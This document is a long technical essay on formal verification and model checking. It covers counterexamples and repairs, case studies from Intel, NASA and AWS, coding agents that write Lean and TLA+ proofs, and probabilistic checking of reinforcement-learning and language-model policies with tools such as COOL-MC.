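A single trace shows only one way to fail. *Controlling the Generation of Multiple Counterexamples in LTL Model Checking* (Kromodimoeljo, 2014) gives the example of a cash machine that doesn't pay out the 500 dollars a customer requested. An automatic payment may have emptied the account, the keypad may have garbled the PIN, or the customer may have reached the daily limit. A programmer can fix one cause and run the checker again. But a safety analyst often can't remove every hazard, because perfect safety is impossible or too expensive, so the analyst needs to know all the ways to reach the unsafe state to judge how likely each is.

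Listing every trace isn't practical. The faulty lock has infinitely many violating traces, since process 1 can enter and leave any number of times before the collision. Most checkers stop at the first trace, and those that continue often produce slight variations of it. The analyst can change the model or the formula to exclude the first trace and run the checker again, but Kromodimoeljo warns that this is slow and error-prone. His method lets the analyst restrict the search without changing either, for example by requiring every state in the trace to satisfy a condition. If we require that the faulty lock's two processes are never both in t, the search finds no violation, so every violating trace must pass through tt0.

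Vick, Kang and Tripakis (2021), in *Counterexample Classification*, automate the search for distinct kinds of violation. The user supplies a list of predicates that may matter, such as "this message is secret", and the program repeats these steps:

1. Find a violating trace.
2. List all the facts about it that the predicates can express.
3. Check that every trace with these facts violates the property.
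4. Drop any fact that isn't needed to guarantee a violation.
5. Block every trace that has the remaining facts, and search again.

If traces have a maximum length, the process always ends. If it succeeds, the resulting classes cover every violation up to that length. In one example, Alice and Bob exchange messages that Eve can see, and Eve must never read a secret message. She learns their key when she sees an encrypted message. There are infinitely many violating traces but only two classes. In the first class, somebody sends a secret without encrypting it. In the second, somebody sends an encrypted secret after an earlier encrypted message has revealed the key to Eve.

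On two variants of the Needham–Schroeder protocol, the program reduced hundreds of thousands of counterexamples to a handful of classes, which correspond to known attacks. The classes depend on the predicates, so two users may get different classes. If the predicates can't describe some violation, the program stops and reports this so that the user doesn't mistake an incomplete list for a complete one.

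The same idea is useful for failed tests. *Model-based Fault Classification for Automotive Software* (2022) groups failures that have the same sequence of events and intermediate conditions, allowing for small differences in timing. Engineers then need to inspect only one failure from each group.

An analyst can also compute all the states that can lead to the unsafe one, by continuing the backward search until it finds no new states. For the faulty lock, this set contains 17 of the 18 states, all except nn1, in which neither process can move. A set this large is of little use, but in a system with rarer faults, the set can identify the states that operators should avoid. It doesn't distinguish between causes or give their probabilities.

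### Repairing the system and checking it again

Once the engineer confirms a violation in the program, its trace can become a regression test, which developers rerun after every change to check that the fault hasn't returned. For the lock, the test could pause process 1 after it finds the lock free, let process 2 try to enter, and fail if both get in. The corrected program can't be paused between testing and setting the lock, so this test would no longer work. A better test lets process 2 try to enter at every point where the scheduler can switch processes.

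Model checkers can also produce tests for acceptable behaviour. To test what happens when process 2 enters straight after process 1 leaves, the engineer asks the checker to prove that this order of events never occurs. The counterexample is a sequence of steps that produces it. Kromodimoeljo calls such a deliberately false claim a trap property.

After a repair, the engineer has to check all the properties again, because fixing one can break another. For example, an engineer might replace the lock with a flag for each process. A process raises its flag, waits until the other's flag is down, enters the critical section, and lowers its flag when it leaves. Mutual exclusion now holds, and the regression test passes. But if both processes raise their flags before either checks the other's, they wait forever. The engineer would miss this without rechecking the progress property.

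Repairs to the model, the property or an assumption also require a new check. If a corrected model has more traces than the old one, a property that used to hold may now fail. The engineer should repeat the vacuity tests too. Citing experience at IBM, Chockler says that about 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously when engineers first checked a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

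## What checks of real hardware and software have found and missed

In 1994 users of Intel's Pentium processor learned that it got some divisions wrong. It gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382, because the division circuit's lookup table lacked five entries. Intel estimated that about one random division in nine billion would show the fault, so testing with random numbers had little chance of finding it. The company set aside $475 million to replace the chips. It first made a concerted effort to verify floating-point circuits formally with its next design, the Pentium Pro.

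### Replacing tests with proofs at Intel

A decade later, Intel's engineers relied on proof for a whole component of the Core i7 processor, the execution cluster. This cluster does the computing for more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small operations into which the processor translates a program. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues describe the work in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (2009).

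Testing can cover only a tiny fraction of such a circuit's behavior. An operation on two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs. A simulation of the full chip ran at two or three clock cycles a second, while the finished processor ran at 2.66 billion. All the simulation run on a large server farm before manufacture equaled a few minutes of running time on one real chip.

The engineers used symbolic simulation instead. Each wire carries a formula over the inputs, stored as a binary decision diagram (BDD), rather than the 0 or 1 of an ordinary simulation, so a single run covers every input. If a BDD grows too large, the tool can replace it with X, for "unknown", which makes the simulation an over-approximation of the circuit.

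The engineers proved that, for each microinstruction and each port through which the processor could issue it, the result equals the one a formal specification computes from the operands. The proofs assumed certain conditions about the rest of the circuit. To establish the internal ones, the engineers wrote an inductive invariant by hand, with about 800 parts. Kaivola and colleagues call finding such invariants "something of a black art". This one was so long because the chip saves power by stopping the clock in idle regions, so many facts that would follow automatically with a running clock need a proof.

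Five to eight people worked on the project at any time, for a total of about 20 person-years. The team was about as large as one that tests such a component, perhaps slightly larger. It kept simulation for early checks but dropped coverage-driven testing, in which testers list interesting scenarios and steer random inputs towards them.

Kaivola and colleagues argue that adding a little formal verification to full testing looks like a poor investment, because testing has already found the easy bugs and only thorough proof finds the rest. Proving part of a component doesn't reduce the testing needed either. Testers test the scenarios they can list, hoping to also hit ones they didn't think of, so they still have to exercise the proven parts.

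Three bugs got through to the manufactured chip, the fewest for any cluster of the design. Tests of the full chip caught two more that the proofs had missed. In two of the five cases, the engineers hadn't yet verified the logic in question. The other three came from wrong specifications:

- One specification ignored whether a certain store operation signalled an event, and the circuit signalled one wrongly for negative infinity.
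- The circuit correctly followed its protocol with the memory cluster, but the protocol itself produced the wrong kind of fault.
- Circuit and specification had both inherited material from an earlier project, and both lacked a change that the designers had intended, so they agreed with each other.

The comparison with other clusters is rough, because they do different work and the execution cluster's self-contained pipelines suit symbolic simulation unusually well. The engineers were also reporting on their own project, but they list the bugs they missed in detail and trace none of them to an error in a finished proof.

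### The Remote Agent before and after flight

A NASA spacecraft had the same kind of fault as the faulty lock. The Remote Agent, an experimental program, controlled the probe Deep Space 1 without step-by-step commands from the ground. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* reports that Havelund, Lowry and colleagues checked part of the program with SPIN in 1997, two years before it flew.

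The model covered the part of the spacecraft's software that keeps tasks from interfering with each other. If a task needs the camera to stay on, it locks that condition in a table so that no other task can switch the camera off. A background process, the daemon, sleeps until something changes, then compares the table with the spacecraft's actual state. If a locked condition no longer holds, the daemon interrupts the tasks that depend on it.

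The researchers reduced about 3,000 lines of LISP to a 500-line Promela model with only a few tasks and conditions. They checked that a task releases all its locks before it ends, and that G (broken ⇒ F informed) holds, meaning that whenever a locked condition fails, every task depending on it eventually stops. SPIN explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, depending on the version of the model, in at most 20 seconds. It found five errors, of which one violated the rule about releasing locks, three violated the temporal formula, and one made the program do some work twice.

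One of the violating traces went like this:

1. The daemon finds the table consistent and sees that no new event has arrived.
2. Before it goes to sleep, a condition fails and the program signals an event.
3. The daemon, having already decided to sleep, does so and misses the event.

The researchers suggested making the test and the wait a single step that nothing can interrupt. The programmers said that they would probably not have found the errors otherwise. Writing the model took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about one week.

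On 17 May 1999 the Remote Agent took control of the probe. Within a day it stopped carrying out commands, because two of its processes were each waiting for an event that only the other could send. The cause was the same mistake in another part of the code, where an event had arrived between a test and a wait. More than 300 hours of system-level testing hadn't produced the failure, which needed very unlikely timing.

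The programmers wrote this code after the 1997 check ended, and nobody checked it with SPIN. The purpose of the first check was to try out the technology, not to approve the Remote Agent for flight. A proof about one module does not protect later code from the same mistake, even if the programmers have seen the trace that shows it.

Over the weekend after the failure, Havelund and colleagues tried to find the bug without being told where it was. One group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Another modelled those lines in Java and found the deadlock by Sunday morning, using a tool that translated Java into Promela. Several of them recognised a pattern they had seen in 1997, so a team would probably take longer to find an unfamiliar bug.

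### Checking designs at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage, has checked designs in TLA+ since 2011. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2014), in *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services*, list results for six components:

| Component | Lines of specification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage), network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
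| S3, redistribution of data | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB (database), replication and group membership | 939 | 3 bugs |
| EBS (disk volumes), volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Lock manager, shared data structure | 223 | none found; a liveness bug missed |
| Lock manager, replication | 318 | 1 bug |

The engineer who designed DynamoDB's replication had already tested it with simulated network faults, run it under heavy load for long periods and written informal proofs, which found several bugs. He then learned TLA+ and wrote the specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker, running on ten eight-core machines, found a sequence of events that could lose customers' data. The shortest such trace had 35 steps, with failures and recoveries interleaved with other processing. It is far longer than the faulty lock's four-step trace, and each step stands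 for many instructions in the real program. The engineers don't dismiss such sequences as too unlikely to matter, because they have seen coincidences at least as complicated in systems that handle millions of requests a second.

In one case, model checking was as useful for testing a fix as for finding the bug. The 2015 version of *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* describes a known bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. The model checker found it in seconds. It then found that the fix, which the team had already reviewed, failed on a different trace. A stronger fix passed the check.

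The missed bug in the lock manager was a liveness bug, and the engineers had checked only safety. The engineers also know of a kind of failure that their specifications don't cover, in which a server slows briefly, clients time out and retry, and the extra load slows the server further. No step is a logical error, and the system still makes progress, but customers can't use it.

*Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reports that AWS simulates such overloads rather than proving their absence, and that the tools for understanding them are still at an early stage. It also corrects the earlier account of how easy TLA+ is to learn. In 2014, engineers at every level were getting useful results in two to three weeks. By 2025, AWS had found that many engineers struggled with it. The early users may have done better because they were volunteers. Use of TLA+ did spread, and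 AWS (2023) reported in slides that its code repositories contained more than 100 TLA+ models. But many teams now use P, a language in which a design is a set of state machines that send each other messages. This is closer to how Amazon's programmers already think.

The S3 team used P when it changed the service so that a read always returns the latest completed write, and checking the design removed several errors early on. For the Aurora database, a model in P and TLA+ let engineers reduce a distributed commit from two network round trips to one and a half. Brooker and Desai don't report how many bugs were found or how many steps it took to reach them, so the 35-step trace remains the best-documented example from AWS. All of these reports come from people who promoted the methods inside the company.

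### What a proof takes for granted

Engineers who hear about TLA+ usually ask how they can know that the code implements the verified design, and according to the 2015 paper, they can't. A verification result relies on several things it doesn't prove: the model, the specification, the assumptions about the environment, the compiler and other software that turn the checked text into a running program, and the checker itself. Together they form the trusted computing base.

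Some projects remove the gap between model and code by proving the implementation itself correct. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three such systems, all of which had machine-checked proofs. Two of them, IronFleet and Verdi, keep several servers in agreement so that a service survives when some of them crash. The third, Chapar, stores data on several servers and guarantees that nobody sees an effect before its cause.

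| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Protocols | 0 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Unverified layer between the proven code and the operating system | 11 |

Most of the bugs came from wrong assumptions about the environment. Verdi's server was written as if one read from the network would always return a whole request, and it crashed when the network delivered only part of one. Chapar's algorithms were designed for a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated old update could overwrite a newer one, so a client could see a reply without the message it answered. Verdi also saved a snapshot of its data every 1,000 events but erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost the data.

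One crash happened inside verified code. When a server came back after missing more than 500,000 requests, another server used a verified function to list the missing entries. The function calls itself once for each entry, so the program ran out of stack memory. The proof covered what the function computes, but assumed unlimited memory.

IronFleet's specification didn't require a server to carry out each request exactly once. The implementation did this, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable it, the program still passed verification. A bank using the altered program might charge a customer twice. The developers replied that they knew of the omission and that their notion of the guarantee didn't include this requirement. In Chapar, a check on a client program always passed because it repeated the condition of the branch that contained it.

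Two bugs in IronFleet's verification framework could make it accept incorrect programs. One occurred only with incompatible libraries, and the other only when an operating-system signal arrived at the wrong moment. These bugs are the most worrying in principle because they undermine every result from the tool, but neither produced a wrong answer in the servers as written.

Fonseca and colleagues searched three verified research prototypes for protocol bugs for more than eight months and found none, whereas mature unverified systems have many. IronFleet, the one with the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in the layer next to the operating system. The proofs therefore seem to have prevented bugs in the parts they covered. However, three prototypes are limited evidence, and the researchers concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have undercounted faults elsewhere.

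The toolkit built in response tests only the unproven code at the boundary with the proven code. It duplicates and reorders messages, interrupts disk writes, and makes system calls fail without cause. It also introduces errors into the implementation to check whether verification catches them. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Comparing recorded traces with the model

Where the proof concerns a separate model, comparing logs of the real program with that model narrows the gap. For the lock, suppose that an engineer has proved the corrected model safe, while the real program still tests and sets the lock in two steps. The comparison then takes four stages:

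1. The program logs an event each time a process enters or leaves the critical section.
2. The engineer assigns each kind of event to an action of the model, here "enter" or "leave".
3. A tool reads the log and keeps the set of model states that fit it so far, starting with the initial states.
4. If the set becomes empty, the program has done something that the model forbids.

On the log "process 1 enters, process 1 leaves, process 2 enters", the set of possible model states goes from {nn0} to {cn1}, {nn0} and {nc1}, and the log passes. On "process 1 enters, process 2 enters", the set is {cn1} after the first event. The model doesn't let process 2 enter in that state, so the set becomes empty and the tool reports a mismatch. The engineer then knows the safety proof doesn't apply to this program.

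The tool can find the mismatch only if the two processes collide while the log is being recorded, so all 300 hours of the Remote Agent's tests would have passed. Logs from production help because a service in use runs far longer than any test, and under conditions testers didn't think of.

A wrong run also passes more easily when the program records less, because more model states fit the log. Suppose the log contains only changes in the value of the lock. In a collision, process 1 changes it from 0 to 1, process 2 writes 1 again, and the first process to leave changes it back to 0. The log shows 1 and then 0, just as it would if only one process had entered, so the tool accepts it.

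In 2023, AWS built PObserve, a tool for such comparisons. It checks structured logs against a specification in P, both during tests and in production. Brooker and Desai describe a different approach for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. The engineers proved properties of an implementation in Dafny, then compared its outputs with those of the faster Rust version that customers use.

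Individual assumptions can be checked in the same way. At Intel, the proofs about the execution cluster assumed that the surrounding circuits behave in certain ways. The engineers translated every such assumption into a small checking program that ran alongside simulations of the full chip. If a simulation violated an assumption, a proof had excluded behaviour that could occur. Kaivola and colleagues found these checks extremely useful and corrected many assumptions as a result.

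### Models and proofs written by coding agents

Writing the model of the Remote Agent took 12 times as much work as checking it. Coding agents, language models that write and run programs, can now do some of that writing, but they also produce much more code that needs checking. *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in June that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent, had written no code by hand for eight months. In September 2026 Cherny described bugs found when a language model formalised the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. One person replied that a proof covers only the model and the specification it was given.

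Other developers report that formalising code exposes bugs. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, found that leading language models often missed bugs when reviewing its C++ code but found them when they had to construct proofs about it, according to Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026). A likely reason is that a reviewer can skip a difficult case, while a proof is incomplete until it covers every case. This is one company's experience with its own code, not a controlled experiment.

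Agents differ in how much help they need. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but needed him as a "project manager". Syme (2026) reports in *Lean Squad* that the automated workflow of that name produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three codebases with almost no human work. The workflow also found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. The bugs are better evidence of its value than the number of theorems, because any number of trivial theorems can be true of a program.

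Language models' measured success at writing formal specifications has varied with the task. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that Claude Code wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8 per cent of CLEVER, a collection of programming problems for the proof language Lean. On eleven larger systems, leading models wrote correct TLA+ syntax but had trouble matching the system's behaviour and choosing suitable invariants. A likely reason is that a specification of an existing system has to reproduce details that may appear only in the code, whereas a small problem comes with a description of what the program should compute.

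Lean's kernel, a small independent program, checks every completed proof, so an agent can't easily get a false one accepted. But the agent can still prove a theorem that is weaker than its reader thinks. In *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, Pant (2026) therefore advises engineers to validate the specification before generating the code or the proof.

A compression program was written and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems, which kirancodes.me reproduces, is that compressing any data below one gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original. A program that returned its input unchanged when compressing and decompressing would also satisfy this theorem. The theorem doesn't cover files that another program produced or that an attacker altered.

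*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) describes a weekend test in which a Claude agent checked the program with tools that generate unusual inputs and watch for memory errors. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified program's own code, but it found two bugs outside what the proofs cover. One allowed a denial-of-service attack, and the other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need to run.

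## Computing how likely a policy is to reach an unsafe state

So far, a system has counted as safe only if no trace violates the property. When chance affects the outcome, this standard is often impossible to meet. A robot on a wet floor can always slip, however carefully it moves, so it is more useful to compute how likely it is to fall. To do this, we model the system as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent chooses each action and chance determines the next state.

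Suppose the robot must pass three positions and can take a fast or a slow step at each:

| Action | Advances | Stays | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Slow | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The model has five states: the three positions, "across" and "fallen". A slow step advances the robot with probability 0.49, makes it fall with probability 0.01, and otherwise leaves it in place to try again. A robot that keeps stepping slowly therefore has probability 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 of falling before it advances.

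### From a policy to a Markov chain

A policy picks one action in each state. If we delete all the other actions from the MDP, each state has a single probability distribution over next states, so the result is a Markov chain.

The policy may be a trained neural network, and the checker doesn't have to analyse its weights to build the chain:

1. Start with the initial state.
2. Run the network on that state to see which action it picks.
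3. Add every state that this action can lead to, with its probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new state until there are none left.

This works for a network of any size or design, because it uses only the network's outputs. It also leaves out every part of the MDP that the policy never reaches.

### Requirements with probabilities

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is like CTL, but replaces "on all paths" and "on at least one path" with a bound on probability. P≤0.1 (F fallen) means that the robot falls with probability at most 0.1, and P≥0.9 (¬fallen U across) means that, with probability at least 0.9, it gets across without falling first. Formulas can also include a step limit, as in F≤20, which means "within 20 steps".

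Guaranteeing an outcome with probability 1 is weaker than guaranteeing it on all paths. A robot that always steps slowly could stay at the first position for ever, so not every path ends in "across" or "fallen". But the probability of staying n times in a row is 0.5ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the robot gets across or falls with probability 1. Excluding such a trace in the lock example required a fairness assumption, which isn't needed here because staying for ever has probability 0.

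Developers usually train policies to maximise a reward, which can't express a bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, points out that a reward can penalise collisions, but only trades them off against progress.

### Solving for the probability

Let x(s) be the probability of ever falling, starting from state s. Then x(fallen) = 1 and x(across) = 0, and every other state satisfies

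x(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · x(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. For a policy that takes one fast step and then steps slowly at the other two positions, this gives

x₃ = 0.49 · 0 + 0.5 · x₃ + 0.01

x₂ = 0.49 · x₃ + 0.5 · x₂ + 0.01

x₁ = 0.9 · x₂ + 0.1.

The first equation gives x₃ = 0.02, the second x₂ = 0.0396 and the third x₁ = 0.1356. Because the positions come one after another, we can also multiply the chances of passing each one:

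| Policy | Probability of falling | P≤0.1 (F fallen) |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 | violated |
| Always slow | 1 − 0.98³ = 0.0588 | satisfied |
| Fast, then slow twice | 1 − 0.9 × 0.98² = 0.1356 | violated |

The equations can have more than one solution. If the robot could enter a charging dock that it never leaves, the equation for the dock would be x = x, which any number satisfies. So the checker first finds all the states from which a fall is impossible and sets their values to 0.

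### Counterexamples made of several paths

A single trace can refute an ordinary safety property, but a single fall doesn't refute P≤0.1 (F fallen), because that property allows a fall with probability up to 0.1. A counterexample to it is a set of paths that end in a fall and whose probabilities add up to more than 0.1.

For the third policy, the most likely such path is to fall at once, with probability 0.1. This only equals the bound, so we need another path. The next most likely is to advance and then fall on the first slow step, with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. Together the two paths have probability 0.109, which exceeds the bound, so they are enough for a counterexample. Infinitely many other paths make up the rest of the 0.1356. Nearly all of the counterexample's probability comes from the fast step, which also suggests how to repair the policy.

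Other counterexamples are much larger. If we tighten the bound to 0.05, the policy that always steps slowly violates it, but the smallest counterexample has 43 paths. Many of them differ only in how often the robot stays in place, so an engineer would learn more from "stay any number of times, then fall" than from the full list. With a strict bound, there may be no finite counterexample. For example, a slow robot at the last position falls with probability exactly 0.02, which violates "less than 0.02", but any finite set of the paths on which it falls has a total probability below 0.02.

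### The best and worst that any policy can do

Before training a policy, an engineer may want to know the lowest and highest probabilities of eventually reaching an unsafe state over all policies. In PCTL tools, these are written Pmin and Pmax. For each, some policy achieves it by always picking the same action in the same state, so random choices and memory can't lower Pmin or raise Pmax.

Value iteration computes both. It starts with the value 1 for "fallen" and 0 for every other state. For Pmin, each round replaces the value of a state by

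x(s) ← minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′),

and for Pmax it takes the maximum instead. After k rounds, x(s) is the lowest (or highest) achievable probability of falling within k steps. For the first position, Pmin begins 0.01, 0.0199, 0.0297, 0.0382 and rises towards 0.0588, the result of always stepping slowly. Pmax goes 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 and then stops changing, because a fast step never leaves the robot in place.

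The bound of 0.1 lies between Pmin and Pmax, so whether the robot is safe depends on its policy. If Pmax were below the bound, every policy would be safe and the network would not need checking. If Pmin were above it, no amount of training could produce a safe policy, and the engineer would have to change the robot or the floor.

### When to stop iterating

Value iteration often approaches the answer without reaching it, so the checker needs a rule for when to stop. *Certificates for Probabilistic Pushdown Automata via Optimistic Value Iteration* (2023) calls it formally unsound to stop when a round changes the values by less than some small amount.

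We can see why by making the slow step a thousand times slower. The robot now stays with probability 0.9995, advances with 0.00049 and falls with 0.00001. It still has a 0.02 probability of falling before it advances, but the first round raises the value only to 0.00001, and each later round adds even less. A checker that stops when changes drop below 0.0001 would stop after the first round and report 0.00001, which is 2,000 times too low. According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), all model checkers relied on a best-effort stopping rule without guarantees until a few years ago.

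The remedy is to compute an upper bound as well. It starts at 1 wherever a fall is possible, and the checker updates it in the same way. For the last position, with the original slow step:

| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.265 |
| 3 | 0.0175 | 0.1425 |
| 4 | 0.01875 | 0.08125 |

The true probability always lies between the two bounds. After four rounds the upper bound is below 0.1, which proves that a robot starting there meets the requirement. After ten rounds the bounds differ by less than 0.001.

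However, upper bounds can get stuck. Suppose the robot can also wait in its current state. For Pmax, the checker takes the highest value over all actions, and waiting always returns the current value of 1. The upper bound therefore stays at 1, although the true maximum is still 0.271. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) solves this by finding each group of states in which a policy could remain forever, merging it into one state, and considering only the actions that can leave it.

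*Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) avoids this preparation by guessing the upper bound. After five rounds, the lower bound for the last position is 0.019375. Adding 0.001 gives a guess of 0.020375, and one more update lowers it to 0.0201875. If the update does not raise the guess in any state, the guess is a valid upper bound. As with an inductive invariant, the proof takes only one step, regardless of how the guess was chosen.

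### Checking trained networks with COOL-MC

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, presented a tool that builds the chain by calling the trained policy and passes it to the probabilistic model checker Storm. The engineer describes the environment in the PRISM language. The researchers tested networks with three or four layers on a laptop with 8 GB of memory:

| Environment | Query | Answer | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Seconds to build |
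|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | Falls into the water | 0.18 | 17 | 14 | 0.25 |
| Smart grid | Blackout within 1,000 steps | 0.02 | 271 | 40 | 0.48 |
| Taxi | Runs out of fuel | 0 | 8,576 | 252 | 4.78 |
| Stock market | Goes bankrupt | 0 | 14,760 | 130 | 0.3 |
| James Bond (simplified video game) | Game over within 15 steps | 0.23 | 172,032 | 159,744 | 1,997 |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 grid | Expected time to a collision | 471 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 3,106 |
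| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 grid | Expected time to a collision | 546 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 3,909 |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 grid | Expected time to a collision | failed | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 6,619 |

Building the chain takes most of the time. On the 10 × 10 grid, the check itself took only 226 seconds. How much the policy shrinks the model varies widely. The taxi policy reaches 3 per cent of the states. In collision avoidance, two obstacles move regardless of what the agent does, so the chain keeps 93 per cent of the states, though only a quarter of the transitions. That reduction still made the check possible, because Storm ran out of memory on the full 10 × 10 model, which has 119 million transitions.

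A paper on bridge maintenance, also titled *COOL-MC* (2026), shows why it helps to know Pmin. A trained policy decided each year how to spend a limited budget on three bridges. With this policy, the probability that a bridge would fail within 20 years was 0.0355. Pmin was 0, so within the model a better policy could have avoided every failure.

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) used small language models as policies, describing each state in a prompt and reading an action from the reply. On the frozen lake, four of the five models fell into the water with a probability of at least 0.96. The fifth never fell in, but it reached only four states and so couldn't get to the goal, which is at least six moves from the start. This policy passes a check that only measures the probability of falling in, but it would fail a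 requirement such as P≥0.8 (¬water U goal), which also requires reaching the goal. Language models are also slow to query, and one took over four hours on a chain of 17 states.

How often a policy picks a good action is a poor guide to whether it is safe. In his 2026 experiments, Gross had language models write the weights of small networks directly. One network drove a taxi that had to finish two jobs without carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel. It met this requirement with probability 1, although it picked an optimal action in only 37.9 per cent of the states. After the language model corrected the network using a list of optimal actions, the share of states with an optimal action rose to 98.4 per cent, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. The corrected network made fewer mistakes, but unlike the earlier ones, they were in states that affected the outcome.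 A further round of corrections, guided by the model checker, restored the probability to 1.

### Policies that choose at random

Many training methods produce a stochastic policy, which gives each action a probability instead of always picking the same one. The 2022 version of COOL-MC handled such policies by following only the likeliest action in each state. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, instead include every action that the policy might take and weight it by its probability:

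P(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a).

Suppose the robot steps slowly with probability 0.7 and fast with probability 0.3. Each attempt ends in a fall with probability 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.037 and leaves the robot in place with probability 0.35. Over the three positions, the robot falls with probability 0.161. A checker that followed only the most likely action would compute 0.0588 and wrongly accept the policy.

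The same error occurred in a simplified version of the video game Crazy Climber. Checking only the policy's most likely actions gave a collision probability of 0, but the real policy's probability was 1. This is probably because the query had no time limit, so even a small chance of a bad move adds up to certainty over a long enough game. The correct check took 1,313 seconds instead of 146 because the chain had five times as many states. In two other games, both methods gave the same probabilities.

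### Looking inside a verified policy

The probability of an unsafe outcome doesn't explain how a network avoids it. In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) used verification to choose the states on which to study the network. They built the chain for a property that a taxi policy satisfies, ran the network on the chain's states, and recorded each neuron's activation. They then drew a graph in which links between neurons are weighted by the correlation between their activations, and used PageRank to find the most central neurons.

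For the property "finish two jobs", with 206 states, the most important inputs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs completed. When the researchers disconnected these inputs and checked the policy again, the probability of success fell from 1 to 0.25. They think the taxi was then effectively picking one of four destinations at random. For "finish one job", with 12 states, disconnecting the most important inputs reduced the probability of success to 0.

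The second check is good evidence that the network needs these inputs. It is weaker evidence for the graph method, because no taxi could do well without knowing the destination, and the researchers don't report disconnecting low-ranked inputs for comparison. Correlated activations also don't show that one neuron affects another. A more direct test is to disable a neuron that supposedly enforces a rule and see whether the policy still meets the requirement. Gross proposes this test for networks written by language models.

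Disconnecting inputs can reveal a weakness in a policy that passes every check. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), a trained policy chose doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for simulated patients with sepsis. Under this policy, patients survived with probability 0.8751, the highest any policy could achieve (Pmax), compared with 0.633 under the worst possible policy. But the policy depended mostly on how much fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. It may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, which could fail on patients unlike those in the model.

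### What the method needs

The chain has to fit in memory, and in the 2022 tests the limit was somewhere between 52 and 89 million transitions. Combining the model with an automaton for a temporal formula can make it exponentially larger, as Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini warn in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026). The method also can't list every state of an aircraft, because the aircraft's position varies continuously. When a system is too large, engineers can estimate the probability from simulated runs instead.

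The state must also contain everything that affects what happens next. If the robot slips more often when its motor is hot, and the model doesn't track temperature, no single slipping probability is correct. If the network stores information about earlier observations, that memory has to be part of the state too. Adding temperature or memory to the state makes the chain larger.

Finally, the engineer has to know the transition probabilities. The designers of the frozen lake chose its probabilities, but those in the sepsis model are estimates from about 17,000 patient records collected between 2001 and 2012. Storm can compute a survival probability to four decimal places from these estimates, but any errors in them will affect the result.

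An interval MDP relaxes this requirement by giving each transition a range of probabilities. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) computes lower and upper values much as before, but in each round an imaginary opponent, "nature", picks the least favourable probabilities within the ranges. To find them, the checker assigns every outcome its minimum probability, then gives the remaining probability to the worst outcomes first.

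Suppose the engineer knows only that a slow step makes the robot fall with probability between 0.005 and 0.015, leaves it in place with probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise moves it forward. To find the worst case, the engineer first raises the probability of a fall to 0.015, then raises the probability of staying to 0.6, since a robot that stays has to risk another step. The robot then falls with probability 0.015 / 0.4 = 0.0375 at each position, and with probability 0.108 overall. The policy of always stepping slowly met the bound of 0.1 comfortably with the original probabilities, but it exceeds the bound in this worst case.

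More measurements would narrow the ranges and might show that the policy is safe after all. But the ranges account only for errors in the probabilities of outcomes the model includes. If the floor can also collapse and the model has no such transition, the result will be too optimistic however wide the ranges are.

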